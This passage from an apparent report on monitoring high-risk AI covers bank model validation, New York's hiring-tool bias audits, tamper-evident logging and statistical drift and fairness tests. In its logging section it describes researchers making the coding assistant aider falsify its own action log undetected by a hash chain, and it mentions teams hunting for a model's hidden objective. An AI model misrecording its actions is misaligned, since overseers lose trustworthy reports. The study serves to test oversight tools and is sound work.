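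This arrangement makes the validators independent of the lending department, but not of the bank. The new guidance, SR 26-2, is also less specific than the old guidance, SR 11-7, which advised that people with no stake in a model's approval should generally validate it and that banks should review each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 lets banks decide when to review their models and puts more weight on the rigour of a review than on the organisational structure behind it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

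SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents. It would cover the bank's credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads applicants' payslips, although the bank's general risk controls should cover both. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative AI and agents.

There is little public evidence on how well model validation works at banks. Banks do not normally publish validation reports, and supervisors keep most examination findings confidential, so outsiders cannot study banks the way Babic and colleagues studied medical devices. One failure that did become public was at JPMorgan Chase, which lost more than $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, the year after SR 11-7 appeared. The bank's own investigation found that a new risk model divided by the sum of two numbers where its designer had intended their average,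 which made the trades look less risky. The bank's model reviewers had approved it, and the investigation found some evidence that they had hurried under pressure from the trading unit. One case is not enough to judge how often validation succeeds, but this one suggests that a separate review team can still give way to the business it reviews.

SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of financial harm. A bank loses money when it lends to people who cannot repay, so it has a strong reason to investigate those errors. Wrongly refusing an applicant leaves no such loss on its books. A validation team could therefore test default predictions thoroughly and never calculate the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants, unless fair-lending law or the bank's own policy required it.

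### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 deals directly with differences between groups. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

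The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives the impact ratio, which for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require employers to act on the result, according to city guidance cited in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* (2026), though other laws still prohibit discrimination.

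The calculation is simple and works for almost any tool, but it can miss large differences. If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women do, the ratio is 0.82. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 15 men and five women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33, but the published audit would contain only the 0.82 figure.

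Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose the tool with a ratio of exactly 0.8 had 50 more applicants, who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool advanced five of them, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 0.3, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits from 44 reports and found that many of the tools could breach the four-fifths rule when applicants with missing data were taken into account.

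#### Who decides whether the law applies

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the audits and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for candidates.

These numbers may not reflect widespread violations, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips explains that an employer that keeps human managers in the predominant role can properly say the law does not cover it. The employer makes that judgment itself and does not have to publish it.

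If the 18 employers that published audits were the only ones of the 391 using covered tools, compliance with the audit rule was 100%, but if 200 employers used them, it was 9%. Outsiders can't tell which is true from the employers' websites, which is why Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". The published audits may also overrepresent good results. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.8, but an employer with a bad ratio has good reason to give managers a larger formal role and publish nothing. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

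#### What the official review found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". The city department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

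The department also relied on complaints and received very few, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports. Rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them, especially if the employer posts no notice. Those who suspected it had trouble complaining. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

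The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained staff. In September 2026 it announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). That month it also reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over pay, not hiring. Under an unusual monitoring arrangement in the settlement, workers will be able to send details of their trips straight to the department, so it can look for violations without relying only on the company's figures. The department could collect evidence from job applicants in a similar way, though each applicant would know much less about the hiring decision than a courier knows about a delivery.

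### What transfers to other high-risk AI

The practice of making monitoring records public is worth copying. Researchers could expose the gaps in MAUDE and in New York's bias audits because they could read the documents, whereas the AI Act lets a provider keep its monitoring results in its own files. Publication works better with a central archive and a standard format, both of which Gerchick and colleagues recommend. In New York, some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, overwriting the earlier results.

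Incident reporting transfers well to faults that someone can recognise in a single case, such as an outage or a credit score calculated from another person's income, but badly to drift and discrimination, which can be detected only by adding up results from many cases. A bank already has the records to do this, whereas a hospital must first match the results of its scan-reading system with later diagnoses.

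Independent internal validation requires a firm large enough to have a separate risk department, and preferably regular visits from a supervisor. A company with 60 employees and one purchased CV-screening tool has neither. Even that company could keep an inventory of the tools it uses and what each one decides, which takes far fewer resources.

New York's rule on coverage is the part of its law to avoid. The AI Act also lets some providers conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, but they must document their reasons and show them to the authority on request. The exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, such as the bank's credit score. New York could go further and require every large employer to publish a statement each year, even if only to say that it uses no covered tool and explain why. Anyone could then see that an employer that posted nothing was breaking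 the law.

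## Logs and other records of what a deployed system did

The EU AI Act lets the provider decide most of what a high-risk system's logs contain, so the chance of finding drift or discrimination depends largely on what the provider and the bank choose to record.

### What to record about one decision

Suppose the bank refuses a loan on 4 May 2028 and the applicant complains a year later. An investigator would need six items to reconstruct the decision:

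| Item | Example | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 May 2028, 10:02:14 | The bank, and the provider if it runs the model |
| Model version | Version 3.2, with a cut-off of 620 | The provider has the model; the bank has the version number and the cut-off |
| Input, or its fingerprint | Income of €2,900 a month, debts of €6,000 | The bank, and the provider if it runs the model |
| Output | A score of 640 | The bank, and the provider if it runs the model |
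| Human action | A loan officer refused the loan, citing unstable employment | The bank |
| Later outcome | None, because the bank made no loan | The bank, for approved loans only |

With the model version and the input, the investigator can rerun the application and see whether it still scores 640. The score was above the cut-off, so the refusal came from the officer, but the bank could blame the software if the log had no entry for human action.

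Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a system's configuration shows what it could do, and only a record of its operation shows what it did. The bank's manual may require an officer to review every refusal, but that doesn't show that anyone reviewed a particular one. Even a logged click on "confirm" shows only that somebody using the officer's account clicked it, not that they understood the case.

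The input is the most sensitive item, so the log might hold only its hash, a short value computed from the input, whatever its length. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data that give it too. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed logging system for AI agents, hashes sensitive fields so that a company can disclose the original data later and prove that they match the hashes, without storing personal data in bulk in the log.

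Nobody can recalculate a score from a fingerprint (a hash) of the data, so someone must still keep the original data. Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that a hash also fails to hide data that are easy to guess. A monthly income below 20,000 euros, recorded in whole euros, has only 20,000 possible values, so a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second and look for the match. Combining the income with a long, secret random number before hashing prevents this.

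Standards may eventually settle some of these choices. The final draft standard described in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs. According to the German electrical engineering association VDE, a draft European standard, EN 18229-1, covers the events that providers and deployers need for monitoring.

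### Scattered records and limited access

The six items are rarely stored in one place. The bank's web form, the provider's server, the loan officers' software and the repayment ledger may each keep a separate log. Rao and colleagues list this kind of fragmentation as a barrier to monitoring because it makes logs hard to collect and combine. Unless all four systems store the same application number, the investigator has to match entries by time and amount, and the systems' clocks may show different times.

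Participants in NIST's workshops also complained that they could not see information held by other companies. The bank and its provider have the same problem. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

Some uses of AI leave no record in the employer's logs. Staff may consult AI services through personal accounts, which their employer cannot monitor. If a loan officer pastes an application into a public chatbot and follows its advice, the bank's log will show an ordinary human decision.

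Fuller records create a privacy problem, and removing names may not solve it, since times and other details can still identify people. An entry about a dentist in a small town who applied on a particular morning could point to one person. Some monitoring tools therefore report only aggregated patterns, which gives less detail. If the supervisor receives only monthly totals for the whole bank, it can't tell whether one branch accounts for most of the approval gap.

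### Missing outcomes, attributes and feedback

Even a well-organised log lacks facts that are not yet known. If borrowers who default typically do so after 18 months, a bank can't properly judge the loans it approved in May 2028 until late 2029. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes ground truth after deployment as often delayed, costly or unavailable.

A bank's records cannot show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. The bank in the example approves 11,000 applications a month and refuses 9,000. Its records would look the same whether 7,000 of those 9,000 people would have defaulted or only 1,000, although in the second case the system would be turning away 8,000 reliable borrowers every month.

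The bank could approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, say 90 a month, and see how many repay. It would lose money on defaults, and responsible-lending rules may restrict the practice. A national credit register might show whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but applicants accepted by another lender are probably better risks than those every lender refused.

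Protected attributes are often missing too. EU data-protection law prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies, and the bank is not required to use the AI Act's exception for bias checks. The bank can therefore usually compare approval rates by age, which it already knows, but not by ethnicity.

The bank could guess ethnicity from names and addresses, although the guesses may also count as sensitive data. Wrong guesses also tend to shrink the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose ethnic groups A and B each have 10,000 applicants, with approval rates of 60% and 50%, and the method puts one person in five from each group into the other. If these mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the people labelled A have an approval rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%, and those labelled B have one of 52%, so the bank measures a gap of six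 percentage points instead of the true ten.

The bank's data may also never reach the provider. The bank has no legal duty to share outcomes, and Rao and colleagues report that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can block sharing. Rare faults can be missed when each bank's data is kept separate. A fault that affects one application in 10,000 appears about twice a month at this bank, and staff might dismiss it as chance. Across ten banks of the same size, it appears about 20 times a month, but only someone with all ten banks' records would notice.

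### Making later changes detectable

The bank controls most of the evidence about its own decisions, so it could rewrite a record after a complaint. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable. The technique is much older than AI regulation. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another logging system for AI agents, traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping digital documents.

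The bank first hashes record 1. It then joins the result to record 2, hashes the two together, and continues in the same way to produce a hash chain. Each step computes Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ), where Xₙ is the latest record, Cₙ₋₁ is the previous chain value, ‖ means "joined to" and H is the hash function. Each value therefore depends on every earlier record. At the end of the day, the bank deposits the last value, called the commitment, with an outsider such as its supervisor.

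A toy hash function shows the effect. The chain value starts at 0. For each record, the function multiplies the previous chain value by 31, adds the applicant's score and keeps the last three digits. For record 2, this gives 31 × 710 + 640 = 22,650, so the chain value is 650.

| Record | Original score and decision | Original chain value | Chain value after the bank changes record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
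| 1 | 710, approved | 710 | 710 |
| 2 | 640, refused | 650 | 600 |
| 3 | 580, refused | 730 | 180 |
| 4 | 655, approved | 285 | 235 |

The bank deposits the final value, 285. A year later, the applicant in record 2 complains that their score of 640 was above the cut-off, and the bank changes it to 590 to justify the refusal. When the supervisor recalculates the chain from the bank's log, it gets 235 and knows that someone has altered the records. The supervisor can't tell from the final value alone which record changed.

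The toy function is far too weak for real use, because the bank could also change the fourth score from 655 to 705 and the chain would end in 285 again. Nobody knows a feasible way to find such a compensating change with a real hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal characters and would cover the whole record.

The deposit is essential because a bank that keeps the only copy of the chain can change record 2, recalculate everything after it and present a log that passes every check. A chain on its own also can't reveal that the final entries are missing. The hash-chained log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype that filters what AI assistants see on a shared screen, passes its check even when it is empty or its latest entries have been cut off.

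Deposits also have to be frequent, because the bank can freely rewrite anything it has entered since the last one. Someone also has to check the deposits. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) argues that if the keeper of a log knows nobody will check a particular value, it can tamper with the records behind that value undetected.

#### Checking one record with a Merkle tree

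A hash chain is slow to check because proving that one record belongs to it can require working through thousands of others. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the bank hashes each one, then combines the hashes of records 1 and 2 and those of records 3 and 4. It combines the two results into a single value, the root, and deposits the root with the supervisor.

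To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the bank supplies the record, the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The supervisor recalculates the root and compares it with the deposited one. This is called an inclusion proof. For a month of 20,000 records, it needs at most 15 hashes, or about 500 bytes, and the supervisor doesn't have to see anyone else's application. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's proof was 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

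The log's keeper can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in their original order. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how this works for public logs of website security certificates. In their example, a log grows from four entries to seven, and anyone who has the old root needs only one more hash to confirm that the first four entries have not changed.

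Signing and saving a record of each decision is fast enough for a bank. Beshane measured a prototype that signs these records. Making the prototype wait until each record was on disk raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut its speed to about 240 decisions a second. At that speed, it could still process the bank's monthly applications in under 90 seconds. A system that returns its decision before saving the record is faster, but a crash in between loses the record.

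### What an intact log cannot show

If the values match, the bank hasn't changed its entries since the deposit. But it could have entered a false score of 590 in the first place, or never recorded the application.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, an AI coding assistant, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the underlying language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

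Logs can also omit actions without anyone being dishonest. Another coding tool, SWE-agent, which the researchers ran unmodified, left some of the model's actions out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. Careful reading isn't a reliable way to detect altered logs either. When the researchers altered 115 logs in one place each, panels of three people identified only 37% of them and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched logs. These logs recorded the actions of coding agents, not credit scores, but a hash chain works the same way whatever the records contain.

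Zhao's proof of the problem with omissions can be applied to the bank. In one possible version of May, the bank handles 20,000 applications lawfully and records them all. In another, it handles the same 20,000 lawfully but also unlawfully refuses 300 more people, whom it leaves out of the log. The two logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Checking the log alone therefore cannot establish that the bank treated every applicant lawfully, although one authentic record of an unlawful refusal is enough to prove that it did not.

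*Mandato* says its log lets an auditor verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". Given Zhao's proof, the auditor can do this only for entries that someone made and sealed, not for decisions that never entered the log.

### Receipts and second records

One remedy is for the bank to send each applicant a signed receipt with the time and a fingerprint of the form when the application arrives, and a second receipt for the decision. The applicant, or a consumer group acting for them, could later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the log contains the record. The certificate logs that Laurie and colleagues describe work this way. If a log's operator has signed a timestamp for a certificate but can't prove that the log contains it, this is evidence of misconduct or malfunction.

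Few applicants would ever check, but an omission is discovered if even one of the applicants left out does. If the bank leaves out 300 refusals and each of those applicants independently has a 1% chance of checking, the chance that at least one discovers the omission is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that all 300 have receipts, and the bank could withhold receipts from people it plans to leave out. That is harder if it must issue receipts before it knows the scores. A receipt also doesn't show that the score was right.

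A dishonest bank might keep two logs and show one to applicants and the other to the supervisor. Laurie and colleagues warn that the operator of a certificate log could also show different versions to different parties. Crosby and Wallach mention the option of publishing each root where everyone can see it, which would expose the difference.

The bank could also leave records out of search results. If the supervisor requests every refusal of an applicant over 60 and the bank returns only ten out of 20, all ten would still pass their inclusion proofs, which show only that each returned record is in the log. *Notarized Agents* (2026) identifies this weakness in logs of AI agents' actions. The supervisor could instead download the whole log and search it, or the bank could send its records to several independent log keepers.

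A stronger remedy is a second record that the bank doesn't write. In a later test with logs from three coding tools, Dai and colleagues compared each log with an outside record of the traffic between the tool and its model. They detected 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms about fabricated entries in 84 untouched logs. They had set the rules for the comparison before these logs existed.

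For the bank, a national credit register could serve this purpose if the bank must consult it for every application. If the register shows 20,300 enquiries in May and the bank's log contains 20,000 applications, the bank has to explain the other 300 enquiries. The bank's payment records would not be enough, because they don't include refused applicants. Unlike a receipt, the register's record doesn't depend on the bank's cooperation, but it omits applications that the bank rejected before making an enquiry.

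### Committing to causal assumptions in advance

Even with an accurate and complete log, a bank can choose its explanation for a system's decisions afterwards. If women have a lower approval rate than men, the bank can search its data for a legitimate-sounding reason, such as their debts. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that institutions commit to their causal assumptions before deployment.

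The bank would first draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. It would label each route from sex to the decision as allowed or forbidden. For example, it might allow sex to affect the decision through a person's debts but forbid any direct effect. It would publish a commitment to the graph. Each decision would produce a signed packet containing the usual log items, the graph's fingerprint, an estimate of how much each route contributed, and an account of how the decision would have differed for someone of the other sex. The hashes of these packets would go into a Merkle tree.

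The proposal also includes a new measure, the causal harm rate. This is the share of applicants whose decision would change if their sex changed but could influence the result only through forbidden routes. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested it on 10,000 artificial applicants, whom they modelled partly on Palestinian banking statistics. They created four versions of the data and trained a model on each:

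| Version | Approval gap between men and women | Causal harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.6 points | 1.2% |
| Sex acts only through allowed routes | 6.6 points | 0.0% |
| Direct penalty for women | 28.7 points | 43.0% |
| Penalty for people over 55, as a proxy for sex | 9.7 points | 38.6% |

The approval gap is the same in the first two versions and only slightly larger in the fourth, but the fourth version's causal harm rate differs clearly from the others. It is unclear how the fourth version's penalty for age could act as a proxy for sex, because age does not depend on sex in the published equations.

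Kareem and Çeliktaş also used 1,000 records from a German credit dataset and found an approval gap of 8.7 points and a causal harm rate of 20.4%. They assumed a forbidden direct link between sex and the decision, so the result does not show that such a link exists.

The method depends on the graph being right. When the researchers removed the arrow for direct discrimination in the third version, the measured rate fell from 43.0% to 1.2%, although the data still contained the penalty. A bank that wanted a good result could omit that arrow or label a doubtful route as allowed. The packets don't prevent this, because the proposal relies on the institution issuing them to be honest. An outside expert would have to review the graph before launch, and experts may disagree. The two who drew up the study's graph did not always agree on which routes to allow.

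## Statistical tests for drift, error and unfairness

A bank that logs 20,000 applications a month will see its figures change every month, mostly by chance. Statistical tests help it decide which changes are too large to be due to chance.

The two forms of drift need different tests. A lender can detect a shift in the inputs as soon as applications arrive, but it can detect a shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes only when borrowers repay or default.

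### Testing for a change in the inputs

The usual tool in banking is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of applicants in each band of some attribute, such as age, with the share when the developer built the model. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the formula:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

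Here qⱼ is the original share of band j, Pⱼ is its share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. Suppose the bank's applicants have become younger:

| Age | Share when the model was built | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(35/20) = 0.084 |
| 30 to 50 | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln(45/50) = 0.005 |
| Over 50 | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(20/30) = 0.041 |
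| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The bank's PSI of 0.13 therefore indicates a small change.

These thresholds stay the same regardless of the number of applicants. With ten bands and no drift, the PSI averages roughly nine divided by the number of applicants, which is 0.0005 for 20,000 people but 0.18 for 50. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh (2026) calculated the PSI for 30 simulated days on census data that had not drifted, with an alarm threshold of 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two days with 200. The bank has enough applicants each month to avoid this problem, but a branch with 80 a month does not.

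*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that one small band can also dominate the index. A band that grows from 0.5% to 8% of applicants adds 0.21 to the index by itself. The paper proposes replacing the fixed thresholds with a statistical test with known error rates.

Formal statistical tests have the opposite weakness, because with a lot of data they can flag changes too small to matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adds up the shares band by band and takes the largest difference between the old and new running totals. In the table, these totals are 20%, 70% and 100% before and 35%, 80% and 100% now, so the largest difference is 15 percentage points. It then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Du Pisanie and colleagues applied the test to 100,000 customers, of whom 50.5% were men, compared with 50% when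 the model was built. Chance would produce such a difference only 0.15% of the time, so the test rejected stability, although few bankers would care about half a percentage point. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

#### Why an alarm need not mean harm

If younger applicants repay exactly as their scores predict, the PSI has risen but the model is as accurate as before. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), companies use input drift as a stand-in for performance because outcomes arrive late, but it correlates only weakly with real loss of performance. Drift also has several possible causes, such as a change in customers or a failed join between two database tables that left some fields empty.

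The meaning of an input may also have changed. Suppose a scorecard marks people as risky if lenders have made more than two enquiries about them in two months. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody for a marketing campaign, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. The bank would be right to act on that alarm, but it can't tell from the index alone whether its customers have really changed.

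Real loan data drift a great deal. *CredWise* (2026), a study of a credit-assessment system, measured drift against data from 2007 to 2016. The PSI for revolving utilisation (the share of their credit limit that borrowers use) was 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018, though the study notes that this does not establish that the model got worse. In a stress test where nobody refreshed the model, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found a PSI above 0.50 for input features in every period from 2009 to 2018 in loans from the US platform Lending Club. A bank in that position would have had a continuous drift alert for a decade, and its staff would soon have started ignoring it.

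#### Why silence need not mean safety

If interest rates rise and the default rate among the same kinds of borrower doubles from 5% to 10%, the application forms look the same as before and the PSI is zero. Two shifts in the inputs can also cancel out. If applicants' incomes fall while their debts shrink, the average predicted default rate may stay the same, and an analyst who watches only that average will miss both changes.

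A detector that raises few alarms may be missing real drift. Singh's experiment tested maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs at once. This method raised very few false alarms, but with its default settings it missed almost all of the real drift, even when he shifted people's ages by 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught up to 90% of the days with drift.

To detect a change in the relation between applicants' data and default, a bank has to compare predictions with outcomes. If it lends to 1,000 people with an average predicted default rate of 5% over 12 months, it should see about 50 defaults, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 65. The bank has to wait 12 months to make this check, which covers only the people who received loans.

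Some tests miss a lot of drift even when outcomes are known. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found no strong evidence of supervision drift in real credit data. But when the researchers deliberately altered the data to check their tests, the tests responded clearly only to a strong alteration, and only for one type of model. The first result is therefore weak evidence that there was no drift.

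### How many applicants a fairness test needs

Suppose the bank approves about half of its applicants and wants to detect a demographic parity gap of two percentage points. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the power). The number of applicants it needs from each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / d²

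The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for 5% significance and 80% power. The two approval rates, p_A and p_B, are 51% and 49%, and d is the gap of 0.02. The required sample is 7.84 × 0.4998 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 applicants per group. The bank has 10,000 from each group every month, so one month's data are just enough.

The number of applicants needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a one-point gap would take about 39,000 applicants per group, or four months of data. Small minorities are harder to test. If group B had only 500 applicants a month and group A had 10,000, the smallest gap the bank could reliably detect in a month would be about 6.4 points. A monthly test may therefore have the least power for the groups most exposed to discrimination.

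The usual test checks whether the gap between groups differs from zero, which can be too sensitive when the groups are large. A bank that tolerates a gap of up to five points does not need an alarm about a real gap of two. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) therefore tests whether the gap exceeds a stated tolerance. It also tests equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people with a good outcome, here those who would repay. The bank can't identify these people among the applicants it refused.

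### False alarms from many tests

A bank that monitors approval gaps, default rates, missing fields and input drift soon has 20 metrics to test each month. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. False alarms on related metrics tend to occur together, which lowers this chance, but the bank would still get one false alarm a month on average.

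The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 metrics is then tested at the 0.25% level, and the chance of any false alarm in a round falls to at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. Detecting the two-point gap would take about 18,700 applicants per group instead of 9,800, so the bank would need nearly two months of data.

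Singh reports that the correction sharply reduced false alarms in his experiment, but his detailed tables list identical counts with and without it, so the experiment is poor evidence of the benefit. The arithmetic behind the correction does not depend on this experiment. Shen and colleagues list monitoring many metrics efficiently as an open research problem, along with telling relevant shifts from irrelevant ones.

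Testing the same metric repeatedly has the same effect. Running one test a month at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The bank could tighten the standard each time, for example to 2.5% in the first month and half as much in each later month, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. By the twelfth month the standard would be 0.0012%, and only a very large gap would meet it.

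### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

A newer family of tests lets the bank check the results after every outcome and stop the test whenever it likes. The idea comes from gambling. A sceptic who believes the system is faulty starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each outcome. If the system is sound, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the sceptic is unlikely to become rich, and a large fortune is therefore evidence of a fault.

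Suppose the bank tolerates a default rate of 5% among approved loans over 12 months. For each loan, x is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The bank multiplies a running score by

1 + b(x − p₀)

where p₀ is the tolerated rate, 5%, and b is the size of the bet, here 1. A default multiplies the score by 1.95 and a repaid loan multiplies it by 0.95:

| Loan | Outcome | Score (starts at 1) |
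|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | 0.95 |
| 2 | Repaid | 0.90 |
| 3 | Default | 1.76 |
| 4 | Repaid | 1.67 |
| 5 | Default | 3.26 |

The bank raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/a, where a is the highest chance of a false alarm the bank will accept. If a is 5%, the bank raises an alarm at a score of 20.

If the true default rate has risen to 10%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by 0.1 × ln 1.95 + 0.9 × ln 0.95 = 0.0206 per loan. The alarm is raised when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 145 loans with known outcomes. The real average is slightly higher because the last default usually carries the score past 20. A conventional test run only once would need about 150 loans for 80% power, so checking constantly does not require many more loans here.

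#### Why false alarms stay below 5%

If the true default rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1. If the rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. The expected score therefore stays at or below its starting value of 1 in both cases, however long the test runs.

Suppose the bank freezes the score the first time it reaches 20. Freezing doesn't raise the expected score, because no rule for when to stop can turn a fair game into a profitable one. Let q be the chance that the score has reached 20 by some date. The score is never negative, so its expected value is at least 20 × q. That value is also at most 1, so q can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. This holds for any date, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is also at most 5%. Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality.

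The bank has to choose b before it sees the outcome, and the chance of default must stay at or below 5% for each new loan, whatever happened before. The loans don't have to be independent. The order in which results arrive matters, because a default can become known after three months, while the bank needs the full 12 to confirm that a borrower hasn't defaulted. A bank that enters results as they arrive would enter the defaults first and set off a false alarm, so it should wait 12 months for every loan.

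#### Choosing the bet

A fixed bet can miss a default rate that is only slightly above the tolerated rate. With b = 1, the score grows in the long run only if the default rate is above about 7.1%. At 6%, which is still above the tolerated rate, the score tends to shrink, and the alarm has only about a 20% chance of ever sounding. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* by adjusting the bet after each outcome according to past results.

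A long good record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 loans with a 5% default rate, the score with b = 1 has typically fallen to about 0.0000002. If the default rate then doubles, the alarm takes roughly 890 loans instead of 145. The bank can reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the 5% limit then no longer applies to the test's whole duration.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a related test for a model's predicted probabilities. The test detected 96.2% of cases in which drift started in part of the data and spread, but with an average delay of 1,919 observations. Because it accumulates evidence slowly, the test can also miss a brief fault, such as a weekend of corrupted income data.

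#### Testing fairness by betting

Chugg and colleagues use the same method to compare groups. The bank takes one applicant from each group at a time and bets on the difference between the two decisions. To allow a five-percentage-point gap, it subtracts 0.05 from each difference. It runs one bet for each direction, because either group could be disadvantaged. It raises an alarm if either bet's score reaches 2/a.

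The further the gap exceeds the tolerance, the sooner the test raises an alarm. With well-chosen bets, detecting a ten-point gap would take about 1,500 pairs of applicants, or less than a week at this bank. Detecting a six-point gap, which is one point over the tolerance, would take about 37,000 pairs, or nearly four months.

The researchers compared their betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit-default, US census and health-insurance data. Without a correction for repetition, the conventional tests were occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. With the correction, they were usually slower than the betting test. In another trial, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the betting test still kept false alarms within the chosen limit. The test is not guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and later closes.

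### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

All these tests for errors need true outcomes, or labels, which may be expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that supplements a small number of true labels with synthetic ones from a second model.

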